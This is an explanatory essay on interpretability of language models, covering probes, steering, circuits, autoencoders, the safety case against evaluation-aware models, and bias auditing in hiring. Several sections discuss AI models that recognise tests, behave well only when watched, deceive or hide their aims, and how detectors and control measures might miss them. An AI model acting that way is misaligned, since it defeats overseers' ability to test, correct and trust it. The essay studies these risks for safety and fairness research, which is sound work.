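# Why Interpretability of Language Models Might Matter: Safety, Fairness and Better Models

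## What interpretability of language models means

Interpretability is research that explains an AI model's behaviour by examining its internal computations as well as its answers. Much of this research now concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Work in one branch, mechanistic interpretability, aims to reverse-engineer the algorithms a trained network has learned, somewhat as a programmer might reconstruct a program's source code from its compiled form. Researchers disagree about what interpretability is useful for. Some think nobody can justifiably call a powerful model safe or fair without it. Others value it mainly as a way to build better models, and sceptics doubt that it is necessary for either purpose.

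### From text to activations

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains. The model then looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a long list of numbers. All of the model's later computation is arithmetic on these lists.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which the lists pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay out what happens in each layer. An attention block brings in information from earlier positions in the text, so that the list for "it" can take on something from the noun that "it" refers to. A feed-forward block then transforms each position's list separately. Researchers often compare this block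 to a memory, because it detects patterns and adds stored associations in response. If x is the list at some position when it enters the layer, the layer computes

x′ = x + (attention output)

x″ = x′ + (feed-forward output, computed from x′)

and x″ goes on to the next layer. The lists that a layer produces while processing a piece of text are its activations. After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the final list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The model samples a token, adds it to the end of the text, and starts again.

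Each block only adds to a running total, so the final scores are a sum of separate contributions, apart from some rescaling. This lets a researcher measure how much one component directly raised the score of "Seattle" in a sentence about the Space Needle.

The arithmetic depends on the model's weights, which are the numbers each block multiplies its inputs by. No programmer chose them. During training, a program runs text through the network, compares the prediction for each next token with the actual one, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Yascha Mounk in *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that training strengthens connections when the network gets an answer right, weakens them when it gets one wrong, and repeats this billions of times. Developers write the procedure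 and pick the data, but training produces the weights, so an overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten calls the models "grown, not built". The developers end up with weights that perform well but no explanation of why they do.

Researchers can read the numbers inside a language model directly, but making sense of them is hard. Bau contrasts his field with neuroscience, where studying a handful of neurons can take five years, while a computer scientist can record billions of signals in minutes. Most neurons do not stand for a single concept, although early researchers hoped they would. Networks represent more features than they have neurons. A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept people can recognise. Astral Codex Ten gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread", so the activity of neuron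 1 alone does not distinguish "cat" from "chair".

### Testing from outside and looking inside

Black-box testing means judging a model only by its inputs and outputs. A tester can try thousands of prompts, rephrase them, or read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. The chain of thought is also an output, as Bau tells Mounk, and studies have found that it does not fully match the computation underneath. One reason to expect this mismatch, he adds, is that developers train models not to produce offensive or biased text, and that training can clean up the written reasoning without removing the bias. He still thinks the chain of thought is well worth reading.

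White-box methods read or change a model's weights or activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) uses a game from earlier work that shows how they differ from black-box methods. Researchers gave models extra training so that they would hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without stating it. A black-box attack gives the model the words "The secret is" to complete. A white-box attack takes activations from inside the network and converts them into token scores as if they had come from the last layer, to see whether "moon" ranks high. White-box methods require access to the weights, which companies often keep private. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders therefore often cannot examine the powerful models that motivate much of the worry about safety.

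### Probes, steering and the difference between presence and use

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property from a model's activations. The simplest kind can be built from averages alone. For example, a researcher might want to detect whether a text is about cooking, using a simplified layer whose activations have three numbers instead of thousands. The average activation is (0.8, 0.1, 0.3) over many cooking texts and (0.2, 0.1, 0.1) over many other texts. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (0.6, 0, 0.2), the direction in which activations move when a text is about cooking.

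To score a new activation, say (0.7, 0.5, 0.2), the researcher multiplies it by the direction number by number and adds the results:

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.46

The two averages score 0.54 and 0.14 on the same measure, so the midpoint between them is 0.34. The new activation scores above the midpoint, so the probe classifies the text as cooking. Practical probes usually find their direction by fitting it to labelled examples, but they apply it in much the same way. They are also limited by those examples. If every cooking text in the collection was a recipe, the probe may have learned to detect instructions rather than cooking.

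Steering uses the same direction to change behaviour. Subtracting (0.6, 0, 0.2) from the new activation leaves (0.1, 0.5, 0), which scores 0.06, lower than the average text with no cooking in it. The researcher hands the altered list to the next layer and lets the model continue from there. Adding the direction instead should push the output towards cooking. (A low score does not prove that the concept has gone from the network, which may also encode it in directions the probe missed.)

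Now suppose the text is an arithmetic problem: a recipe for four people needs six eggs, so how many eggs do eight people need? Suppose also that the later layers compute the answer only from the second number in the list. The probe correctly detects cooking, but the model does not use that information to compute the answer. Steering lowers the cooking score from 0.46 to 0.06 but leaves the second number at 0.5, so the answer does not change.

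Bau reduces most of his subject to what information a network has and what information it uses. A probe can show only what information the network has. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field's methods, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that even very high probe accuracy does not establish that the network uses the information, because the probe is a separately trained classifier and can learn to extract information that the network ignores.

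### Circuits, dictionaries and descriptions in words

To find out what a model uses, researchers intervene on its computation. In ablation, they set a component's output to zero, or to its average, and check whether the answer changes. In patching, they replace an activation with one from a different run. Zhang and colleagues illustrate patching with a 2022 experiment by Meng and colleagues on the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Meng and colleagues first ran the sentence normally and saved every activation. Then they added random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" improbable. They repeated the noisy run many times, restoring one saved activation each time, and recorded how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered. It recovered most when they restored activations in feed-forward blocks at the words "Space Needle", which apparently retrieve the fact, or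 in later attention blocks at the end of the sentence, which carry it to where the model uses it.

Researchers can repeat such interventions over the connections between components to find a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. They compare a prompt with a minimally altered version, cut connections, and keep those whose loss damages the answer. The circuit counts as faithful if the model still gives its answer with everything else knocked out. This method gives stronger evidence than a probe can, but it takes far more computation. The circuit is also specific to one task and one pair of prompts, so a different pair may yield a different circuit.

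Probes and circuit searches both start from a concept or a behaviour that someone has already chosen. A sparse autoencoder starts from the activations alone. It is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, typically 16 to 128 times as long as the activation itself. If x is the activation, x̂ the rewritten version and a the list of feature strengths, training minimises

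‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The first term penalises inaccurate copies. The second, weighted by λ, penalises the total strength of the features, so nearly all of them stay at zero for any given text. A person or another language model then looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and names the feature by guessing what it represents. Zhang and colleagues also list defects in the dictionaries: some entries never activate, broad features crowd out specific ones, and small copying errors can add up to behaviour that differs from the original model's.

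Newer tools produce sentences without using a dictionary. The activation oracles of Karvonen and colleagues are language models that take another model's activations as part of a prompt. The prompt contains placeholders, and a program adds the other model's activations at those positions in an early layer. A question in ordinary English follows, such as whether the sentiment is positive. After training the oracles on about a million examples with known answers, the researchers could ask new kinds of questions, including what secret word the other model was hinting at.

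In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together without using known answers. One copy turns an activation into a description, and the other turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards a close match between the original activation and the reconstruction. The idea is that if the activation can be rebuilt from the description, the description must contain much of the activation's information.

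The researchers tested one description by intervening on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, the description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the description, rebuilt activations from both versions, and steered the model with the difference. The steering worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". This is evidence that the model used the information in the activation to write the second line, not only that the information was present.

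The descriptions can also be false. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example that quotes a phrase about a white jacket, though the phrase appears nowhere in the text. A reader can catch that error by checking the text, but a false statement about the model's internal reasoning is much harder to catch. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the rate of false claims does not fall during training. Oracles have a related weakness. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that further training on models with a secret word can leave an oracle unable to detect particular concepts, although one would expect it to become a better specialist.

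### Why anyone wants an explanation

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers praised models as interpretable without saying what the word meant or why interpretability mattered. He identified several aims behind it: trust, the discovery of causes, reliable transfer to new situations, useful information for human decision-makers, and fair and ethical decisions. One aim can be met without the others. For example, if trust only means confidence that a model is accurate, good test results are enough and interpretability adds nothing.

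Lipton illustrates the problem of transfer with a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower-risk. The data supported this, because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that kept them alive, and an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. In Lipton's view, people generally want interpretability when the measure they use to score a model differs from what they care about once it is in use. He also distinguishes transparency, which means understanding how the model works, from after-the-fact explanations, which may be informative without describing the mechanism. A chatbot's account of its own answer is an after-the-fact explanation, while a circuit is an attempt at transparency.

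In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) used the mismatch as a test for when an explanation is necessary. Many systems, such as software that sorts mail by postal code, need none, either because mistakes do little harm or because long use has shown that they work. An explanation is needed when people cannot fully specify the problem, because it gives them a chance to notice what the specification left out. An incomplete specification differs from uncertainty. Engineers may not know exactly where a missile is, but they can calculate how far off their estimate might be. They cannot do the same for a requirement that nobody thought to write down. Nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail. A lender may want a "fair" loan model without being able to define fairness completely, and some biases are discovered only afterwards,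 as gender bias in numerical representations of words was. A clinical system may optimise cholesterol control and ignore whether patients will keep to the treatment.

Language models fit this description well, since hardly anyone wants next-token prediction for its own sake. But Doshi-Velez and Kim call explanation only one way to expose such gaps, and they observe that research on fairness and privacy flourished without interpretability once people had formalised the criteria. Their definition also covers anything that presents a system in terms a human can understand, whether or not the explanation comes from activations or weights.

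The case for looking inside therefore has to rest on further claims, which vary in strength. Ferrando and colleagues say only that understanding models has important implications for safety, fairness and better models. Orgad and colleagues make the stronger claim that alignment, the match between a model's goals and human ones, "cannot be fully established without interpretability". Lipton observed that accuracy scores offer little assurance against racial discrimination, and that demands for fairness often become demands for interpretable models. Zhang and colleagues hold that making models bigger is running into bottlenecks and that further progress must come from understanding their internal mechanisms.

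In their strong forms, the claims are that nobody can establish a language model's safety without examining its internals, that nobody can judge its fairness from its decisions alone, and that understanding has to come before further improvement. It is much harder to defend the claim that interpretability is necessary for these goals than the claim that it is useful, because one easier method that does the same job would refute the claim of necessity.

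## The case that safety requires looking inside a model

The claim that safety requires looking inside a model is easiest to defend for models that might conceal something. Testers tend to find an ordinary fault, such as unreliable arithmetic, once they have tried enough cases. But a misaligned model, one whose aims differ from those its developers intended, might behave well whenever someone is testing it and badly afterwards. If so, even a long record of good test results would be weak evidence of how the model will behave in use.

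### From good behaviour to hidden aims

The argument has five steps:

1. The same good behaviour can come from different aims. One model might give honest answers because training made it honest in general, and another because honest answers during testing lead to its release.
2. A capable model may recognise tests, and may behave differently when it does.
3. Developers can run only a finite number of tests, which cover a small part of what the model will meet in use.
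4. So good behaviour in tests does not settle which aim the model has.
5. Whatever makes the two models differ must be somewhere in their weights, so developers have to look there.

An "aim" here is whatever in the model determines how it would behave across all situations, including those nobody has tried. It need not involve consciousness or a plan.

The second step depends on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that models know they are language models and will know, for example, that someone is probably monitoring their chain of thought.

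Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, puts the first four steps into mathematical form. Let θ be a hypothesis about a model's alignment, which fixes how the model would behave in every possible interaction. Under that hypothesis the model produces response a with probability

π_θ(a | h, z)

where h is the interaction so far and z is any other information available to the model, including clues that it is in a test. The model is evaluation-aware if z is statistically related to the test and the model's behaviour depends on z. Now suppose developers run a test protocol E. Two hypotheses θ and θ′ are equivalent under E if

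P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every set of results D that E could produce

Suppose one model always behaves well, and another behaves the same way when something in the interaction indicates a test, but behaves badly otherwise. If every interaction in an evaluation contains such a sign, both models will produce the same results with the same probabilities, and no way of scoring those results can distinguish them. Passing the evaluation rules out many hypotheses about a model, but doesn't determine which of these two it is.

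Santos-Grueiro's result covers both a model that has merely overfitted to the style of test questions and one that changes its behaviour to serve different objectives in different settings. The two look the same within the tests, and the result doesn't require the model to be plotting. Santos-Grueiro also built an example by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. The fine-tuned model complied perfectly when prompts explicitly signalled an evaluation, but behaved differently when the context only implied one. Because Santos-Grueiro trained the model to do this, the experiment shows that such models are possible and easy to make, but not how often ordinary training produces them.

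Santos-Grueiro still calls behavioural tests "necessary but insufficient evidence" of alignment when models are evaluation-aware. The equation above is exact only if the clue never fails. If the model sometimes mistakes a test for real use, the two sets of results differ slightly, and enough tests would expose the difference.

The fifth step is weaker than it looks. If two models with the same design would respond differently to the same input, their weights must differ, so the weights contain the relevant information, but this doesn't establish that anyone can read it.

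### Amodei's essay and the 2027 goal

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that people could learn to read a model's internal mechanisms but might do so too late. He starts from the fact that nobody programmed these mechanisms, and he considers the resulting opacity essentially unprecedented in the history of technology.

He attributes several risks to it. Developers cannot predict harmful behaviour from a mechanism they do not understand, so they struggle to rule it out. They discover jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, only by trying them, but might be able to block them systematically if they could see the model's internals. He thinks outside testing is weakest against deception, because deception also corrupts the evidence testers use to look for it. He compares such testing to asking people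 whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something, but nobody would rely on the answer.

Opacity also makes it hard to tell how serious the danger is. When Amodei wrote, experiments had produced lying and deception in models trained in somewhat artificial ways, but he knew of no solid evidence that a general tendency to deceive people to gain power had emerged naturally. That left theoretical arguments, which some people found thoroughly convincing and others laughable, and he sympathized with both reactions. He expected that, if the danger is real, interpretability would be the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence.

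In the long run, Amodei hopes for a scan comparable to a medical MRI, with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power, susceptibility to jailbreaks, and weaknesses in reasoning. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix the problems they found, and scan it again. He warns against training models directly on the scan's results because he wants the scan to remain an independent check.

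He described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he would bet strongly on a reliable scan within five to ten years, or by 2030 to 2035. Anthropic's own goal was that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. To narrow the gap, he proposed putting more researchers on the problem, requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and restricting chip exports to China. The export restrictions might give democratic countries a one- or two-year lead, part of which they could use to work on interpretability. That lead would not be enough if the scan took the full ten years.

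The 2027 goal is also more modest than the argument from hidden aims requires. A tool could detect most problems and still miss the ones that a model conceals, and those are the problems that ordinary tests miss too. Amodei's own figures indicate how far the field had to go. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, while he believed that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. That would put the share found at about 3% at best. (Amodei also has a business interest here, which he states openly: Anthropic planned to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage.)

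### Routes from understanding to safety

Amodei concedes that knowing a model's features is not yet enough to make the model safer. Three years earlier, *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2022) collected 19 arguments for how interpretability could make models safer. Nanda wrote the list quickly and warned that many entries overlap. Most concern auditing, training, the science of alignment, or relations between the people building AI.

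In an audit, developers examine a finished model and release it only if they are confident that it is safe. Nanda lists auditing for deception separately because he thinks it is much less demanding than a full audit. Researchers who could identify circuits only in random parts of a model might still come across deceptive ones. They could also audit a model partway through training and abandon a bad training run before spending the rest of the money.

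Other entries would make interpretability part of training. The people who rate a model's answers could check whether it reached them for the right reasons. Developers could go further and add an interpretability tool's output to the quantity that training minimises, so that training directly penalises signs of deception. Nanda was sceptical of this and much keener on audits. He reasoned that a model gets no feedback on how it represents its thoughts, so even one that fooled every outside test might be easy to detect from within. Similarly, if aliens could read his mind, he would have no idea how to think deceptively in a way that evaded their instruments. Training against the tool would give the model the missing feedback. Others in his discussion group disagreed. They thought a sophisticated deceiver might evade an audit anyway, and that using the tool in training could stop a model from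 ever becoming one, because a sophisticated deceiver has to develop from a clumsy one that the tool would catch.

Interpretability could also improve safety less directly, by advancing the science of alignment. Researchers who can see why a model gave a bad answer learn more from each experiment than the answer alone would tell them. They might find out whether feared problems, such as hidden objectives, occur in practice, or predict when a larger model will suddenly gain an ability. Finally, several entries depend on what people do with the results. Clear evidence of a deceptive model could persuade sceptics or support a slowdown, regulators could write rules around audits, and rival developers might trust one another more if they could inspect each other's systems.

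A small group rated the entries and ranked "force-multiplier on alignment research" first, followed by auditing for deception and then auditing a trained model. Cooperation between rival developers came last. Nanda told readers not to take these off-the-cuff ratings seriously, but the top entry is still interesting because it does not depend on the argument from hidden aims. Faster alignment research would be useful even if behavioural tests worked perfectly.

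*Three ways interpretability could be impactful* compares the possible uses of interpretability to the three sets of data used in machine learning, which serve to train a model, compare designs and make a final check. The essay rates training as the least promising use, since developers have many other ways to train for good behaviour. It argues that auditing a model's internals would matter most for models that produce convincing but false outputs without hiding how they do it, which an audit could catch. Thorough behavioural tests are likely to reveal more blatant failures, while a model might obscure its internal computation so well that the techniques under study would offer little help. On this basis, the essay considers interpretability only somewhat important. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) is more critical, and disputes interpretability's value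 both for detecting deception and for predicting future systems.

### What fifty passed tests are worth

How much an internal check would add to behavioural testing depends on how well the model recognises tests. Suppose developers believe there is a 10% chance that a new model is misaligned. An aligned model passes every test. A misaligned one behaves well in the tests it recognises and misbehaves in the ones it does not. If it recognises each test with probability r, independently of the others, it passes n tests with probability rⁿ. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the probability that a model with n passes is misaligned:

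(0.1 × rⁿ) / (0.1 × rⁿ + 0.9)

If the misaligned model recognises 95% of tests, it has a 7.7% chance of passing all 50, so a pass on every test still lowers the probability of misalignment from 10% to about 0.85%. If it recognises 99.9% of tests, it has a 95% chance of passing all 50, and the probability falls only to about 9.6%. The developers would then need roughly 2,560 tests to bring it down to 0.85%. If the model recognises every test, no number of tests would lower the probability.

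If we add a detector that reads the model's activations, it might raise an alarm for 80% of misaligned models and 5% of aligned ones. With 99.9% recognition, the chance that a model is misaligned, passes all the tests and sets off no alarm is then 0.1 × 0.951 × 0.2, or about 0.019. The chance that it is aligned and sets off no alarm is 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855. The chance that a model is misaligned, given that it passes all the tests and sets off no alarm, is therefore 0.019 / (0.019 + 0.855), or about 2.2%.

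| Share of tests the model recognises | Probability of misalignment after 50 passes | After 50 passes and no alarm | After 50 passes and an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.85% | 0.18% | 12% |
| 99.9% | 9.6% | 2.2% | 63% |
| 100% | 10% | 2.3% | 64% |

The detector helps about as much against a model that recognises every test as against one that recognises 99.9% of them, which is why looking inside a model is attractive. But the example assumes this result, because it treats the detector's mistakes as unrelated to whatever lets a model recognise tests. A model capable enough to recognise them might also be harder to read.

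It also assumes that developers know the detector's error rates, which nobody knows for real hidden misalignment. To measure how many deceptive models a detector catches, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks such examples. They consider several workarounds and judge them valuable but probably insufficient on their own. Researchers can train a model to deceive and test the detector on it, but a model that learned deception some other way might look different inside. Suppose the detector catches 80% of the laboratory examples but only 20% of real cases. Then the absence of an alarm lowers the probability that the model is deceptive from 9.6% to 8.2% rather than 2.2%, and developers who trusted the laboratory figure would be far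 too confident. If the detector catches only 5% of real cases, the same as its false alarm rate, the absence of an alarm doesn't change the probability at all.

### Nanda's objection

Nanda (2025) explains in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* why he no longer believes that interpretability is the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He still finds the core argument simple and compelling, because a deceptive model can say whatever people want to hear, while faking its internal computation seems much harder. But he objects that people who make this argument judge behavioural tests more strictly than interpretability. The best tools for separating a network's overlapping features make errors, so researchers can miss things even when a model isn't trying to hide them.

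The hardest problem is proving that a model contains no deceptive circuits. Finding one would be informative, but failing to find one might only mean that the search missed it. Nanda asks whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough to be sure. In the discussion under the post, one researcher estimated that existing explanations cover 20–50% of the tiny parts of a model that they set out to explain. Understanding nearly everything would ease the problem, and the AI researcher Leo Gao is among those who argue for aiming at full understanding. Nanda doubts that even 99.9% would be safe, because many small mechanisms that each make sense alone might combine into something unexpected.

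The worked example shows how hard it is to rule out misalignment. Suppose the developers want to reduce the chance that their model is misaligned from 9.6% to one in a thousand. With the same rate of false alarms, their detector would have to catch about 99.1% of misaligned models. Nanda wrote that he would "be shocked" if probes gave more than 99% confidence on new generations of models and on inputs unlike their training data.

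But he draws the same conclusion about tests from outside, and does not expect current lines of research to produce highly reliable safeguards for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by any method. He proposes combining imperfect methods in layers. Some would work from outside, such as having a second language model read the chain of thought, questioning many copies of a model to look for inconsistencies, or editing a model's written reasoning so that it appears to have concluded that it is not in a test. Interpretability would add a signal whose errors may differ from those of the outside methods. In the example, suppose a monitor of the chain of thought had the same error rates as the internal detector and made its mistakes independently. If neither raised an alarm, the probability would fall from 9.6% to about 0.5%. That independence is doubtful, because the same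 cause could make both fail.

Nanda also suggests using interpretability to improve the tests, for instance by steering a model so that it doesn't recognize that it is being tested. This could help more than the detector. If steering cut the recognition rate from 99.9% to 95%, the probability after fifty passed tests would be 0.85%, compared with 2.2% for unmodified tests and a detector that raised no alarm.

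His pessimism is a forecast about research, and he calls such forecasting highly questionable. He does not feel able to predict what large numbers of AI systems doing interpretability research might achieve. He is more hopeful about safeguards for powerful systems short of superintelligence, but even there he would not put interpretability first. He thinks monitoring the chain of thought is probably an easier gain.

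### Useful, necessary and sufficient

The first version of Nanda's post, dated 4 May 2025, argued against the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI. He later added a correction after reading Amodei's essay more closely and noticing that it does not explicitly make this claim. A footnote in the essay says that interpretability is not the only tool for reducing risk. Nanda and Amodei disagree about how reliable interpretability could become, but neither thinks developers should do without it or depend on it alone.

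Hardly anyone claims that interpretability would be enough to make a model safe. Finding a dangerous tendency does not remove it, and somebody still has to decide not to release the model. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) takes one of the stronger positions in favour of interpretability. It argues that developers should treat it as a design principle for alignment rather than an extra diagnostic, because stress-testing and training on human preferences cannot reliably expose internal deception. The paper still grants that mechanistic interpretability alone cannot solve the problem.

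The argument from hidden aims does support the claim that interpretability is useful. A detector adds information if, among models that pass every test, it flags misaligned models at a higher rate than aligned ones. It doesn't have to be very accurate, but developers need some idea of how accurate it is.

It is harder to show that safety requires looking inside a model than to show that looking inside helps. If a safe model and a dangerous one give identical results in every test that developers can run, the developers cannot tell from those results which one they have. A commenter on Nanda's post concludes that they would then have to look inside. The commenter adds that if both models gave the same safe responses to every possible input, there would be no danger to detect. The case for necessity therefore depends on the gap between the inputs that developers test and those the model will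 receive. Anything that narrows this gap weakens the case, including tests that are harder for the model to recognise as tests.

Developers may also be able to prevent serious harm without knowing a model's aims. Researchers in AI control assume that a model might be misaligned and design restrictions to keep it from doing serious harm anyway. Another commenter on the post, who works on control, points out that these measures rely on what a model is unable to do, which is harder to fake than good intentions. He also doubts that evidence from a model's internals would convince other people that the model is deceptive, which counts against Amodei's hope for a smoking gun. But restrictions that work on a moderately capable system may fail on a far more capable one.

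So the argument that safety requires looking inside a model holds only under two conditions. Developers must want high confidence in the model's aims, rather than only limits on what it can do, and the model must recognise tests so well that more or better tests could not provide that confidence. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes roughly this situation. It argues that without effective lie detection, a path to high-confidence alignment is "very difficult to envision", because developers would have to trust that models cannot game the evaluations. It also warns that releasing an untrusted model with lie detection as the only protection is risky.

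## The case that judging bias requires looking inside a model

Unfair results are easier to observe than hidden aims. An employer that screens applications with a model can count how many people it selects from each group. The count covers real decisions, so the employer would see a disparity even if the model could recognise tests and behave differently in them. Working out why the model selects fewer people from one group is harder, and the case for looking inside the model rests mostly on the need to explain this.

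### Unequal treatment and unequal results

US employment law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment is treating someone less favourably because of their race, sex or other group membership. Disparate impact is when a rule produces unequal outcomes between groups even if it never mentions them, as when a minimum height excludes more women than men. Employers can be liable for either, whether a person or an automated system makes the decision, according to Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026).

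Under Title VII, the main federal statute on employment discrimination, an employer can defend a tool that produces unequal outcomes across groups (a disparate impact) by showing that the tool is job-related and consistent with business necessity, as National Law Review's *AI Employment Law* explains.

Suppose a model screens 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. It selects 300 from group A and 210 from group B, so the selection rates are 30% and 21%, and their ratio is

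0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70

The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment practice, treats a ratio of selection rates below 0.80 as a sign of disparate impact. This model's ratio is below that threshold. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because if the model selected both groups at the same underlying rate, a gap this large would appear less than once in 100,000 samples of this size.

The ratio doesn't reveal the cause. Suppose some applicants hold a professional certificate that helps with the job. Two quite different models could produce the same totals:

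| | Group A | Group B, if fewer hold the certificate | Group B, if the model marks the group down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate holders selected | 240 of 400 (60%) | 132 of 220 (60%) | 168 of 400 (42%) |
| Others selected | 60 of 600 (10%) | 78 of 780 (10%) | 42 of 600 (7%) |
| All selected | 300 of 1,000 | 210 of 1,000 | 210 of 1,000 |

The employer can tell these models apart without looking inside either, by breaking the results down by certificate. But the breakdown doesn't show whether using the certificate is fair. If we replace "holds the certificate" with "has never had a gap in employment", every number for the first model could stay the same. Legal 500 lists continuous employment, graduation year and zip code among the variables that can act as stand-ins for a protected characteristic, even when nobody enters the characteristic itself. To find out whether an unbroken record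 predicts good work, the employer needs evidence about how people perform in the job, which neither the selection figures nor the model's activations can supply.

### Swapping the names

In a name-swapping test, a researcher submits many applications twice each, once with a name typical of group A and once with a name typical of group B, and changes nothing else. If the results consistently differ, the names must be the cause. If the model that marks group B down identifies the group only from the name, putting group B names on the 1,000 group A applications would cut the number selected from 300 to 210. The same swap would not change the results of the model that relies on certificates.

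The test therefore provides evidence about cause, which a selection ratio does not. But a model that penalises gaps in employment would pass it while the ratio stayed at 0.70. A language model also reads the whole application, where a school, a club or a turn of phrase may indicate the applicant's group as clearly as the name does. Both copies keep those clues, so the swap can understate how much group membership matters. The swap can also mislead because names suggest age, class and nationality, and the model may be reacting to one of those instead.

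Some failures come from how researchers summarise the results. If they record only acceptance or rejection, they will miss changes in the scores of applicants far from the cut-off. If they average over all jobs, they may miss a model that favours a group for nursing and marks it down for engineering. Careful researchers can compare scores, separate the jobs, and swap postcodes and schools as well as names, but they can only swap the clues they think of.

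### The case for internal access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outside auditors need more than black-box access. The results of black-box audits depend on which inputs the auditors choose. A system may pass simple statistical tests for non-discrimination even though its underlying reasoning is biased. Developers who know the tests in advance can also adjust the system's answers to those tests without correcting the flaw.

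A change to the hiring example shows how a biased model might pass. Suppose 600 of the group B applicants hold the certificate, and the model selects 45% of them and 7.5% of the other 400. It then selects 270 + 30 = 300 applicants from group B, the same number as from group A, so the ratio is 1.0. Yet a group B applicant has only three-quarters of the chance of an equally qualified applicant from group A. A breakdown by certificate would expose this bias, and a name swap might too, so the example is at least as strong an argument for better tests as for looking inside the model.

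The advantage of internal access is clearer when someone has to repair the model. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box tests offer little guidance on repairs beyond training the model on the cases it got wrong, which may leave the underlying problem in place. Orgad and colleagues similarly argue that standard evaluations detect failures without explaining their causes. They count bias among the faults that can persist or worsen as models grow. Many commercial systems also add filters around the model, so an auditor who sees only the final output can't tell whether the model is fair or a filter is hiding its bias.

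Casper and colleagues consider an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users who say they are conservative or liberal. Testing examples can reveal pandering, but finding none is weak evidence that it never happens. If a probe could not predict users' declared politics from the model's activations, that would be stronger evidence that the model will not respond to those politics.

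A hiring model would rarely pass such a check, even if it treated everyone alike. In the example where fewer group B applicants hold the certificate, a probe that detected only the certificate could predict an applicant's group correctly 59% of the time, because it would be right about the 400 certificate holders in group A and the 780 non-holders in group B. The model in that example does not use group membership, so a successful probe is not evidence of disparate treatment. Experiments on locating and removing bias therefore also alter the activations.

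Knowing the mechanism could also help auditors predict how a model will behave in untested settings. If they found that a model lowers an applicant's score for any gap in employment, they could expect it to disadvantage parents returning to work, whichever company used it. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to analyze large systems this thoroughly.

Finally, people who lose a job or a loan may want to know why. Casper and colleagues cite the US standards agency NIST, which asks that an explanation correctly reflect how the system produced its output. A language model's own account of a decision tends not to meet that standard. Black-box methods can look for a change to the application that would have reversed the decision, but they can also misidentify the cause. For public authorities, legitimacy is also a concern. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* describes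 opacity as a threat to officials' ability to account for the systems they use, though it adds that people may overestimate the problem.

Casper and colleagues ask for much besides interpretability. White-box access also lets auditors fine-tune a model or search for inputs that make it fail. The researchers also ask for "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation and the developers' own test results. For bias, this may be the most useful kind of access. If the developers trained a model on ratings from an unrepresentative group, auditors who knew this would have a good idea which biases to look for. So when black-box access is insufficient, auditors may need something other than interpretability.

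Developers object that auditors might leak their models. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could run their analyses through a restricted interface or work at the company's own site, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. De Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, also favoured full transparency only for oversight bodies, because publishing everything could expose personal data, help people game the system and make companies lose their competitive edge.

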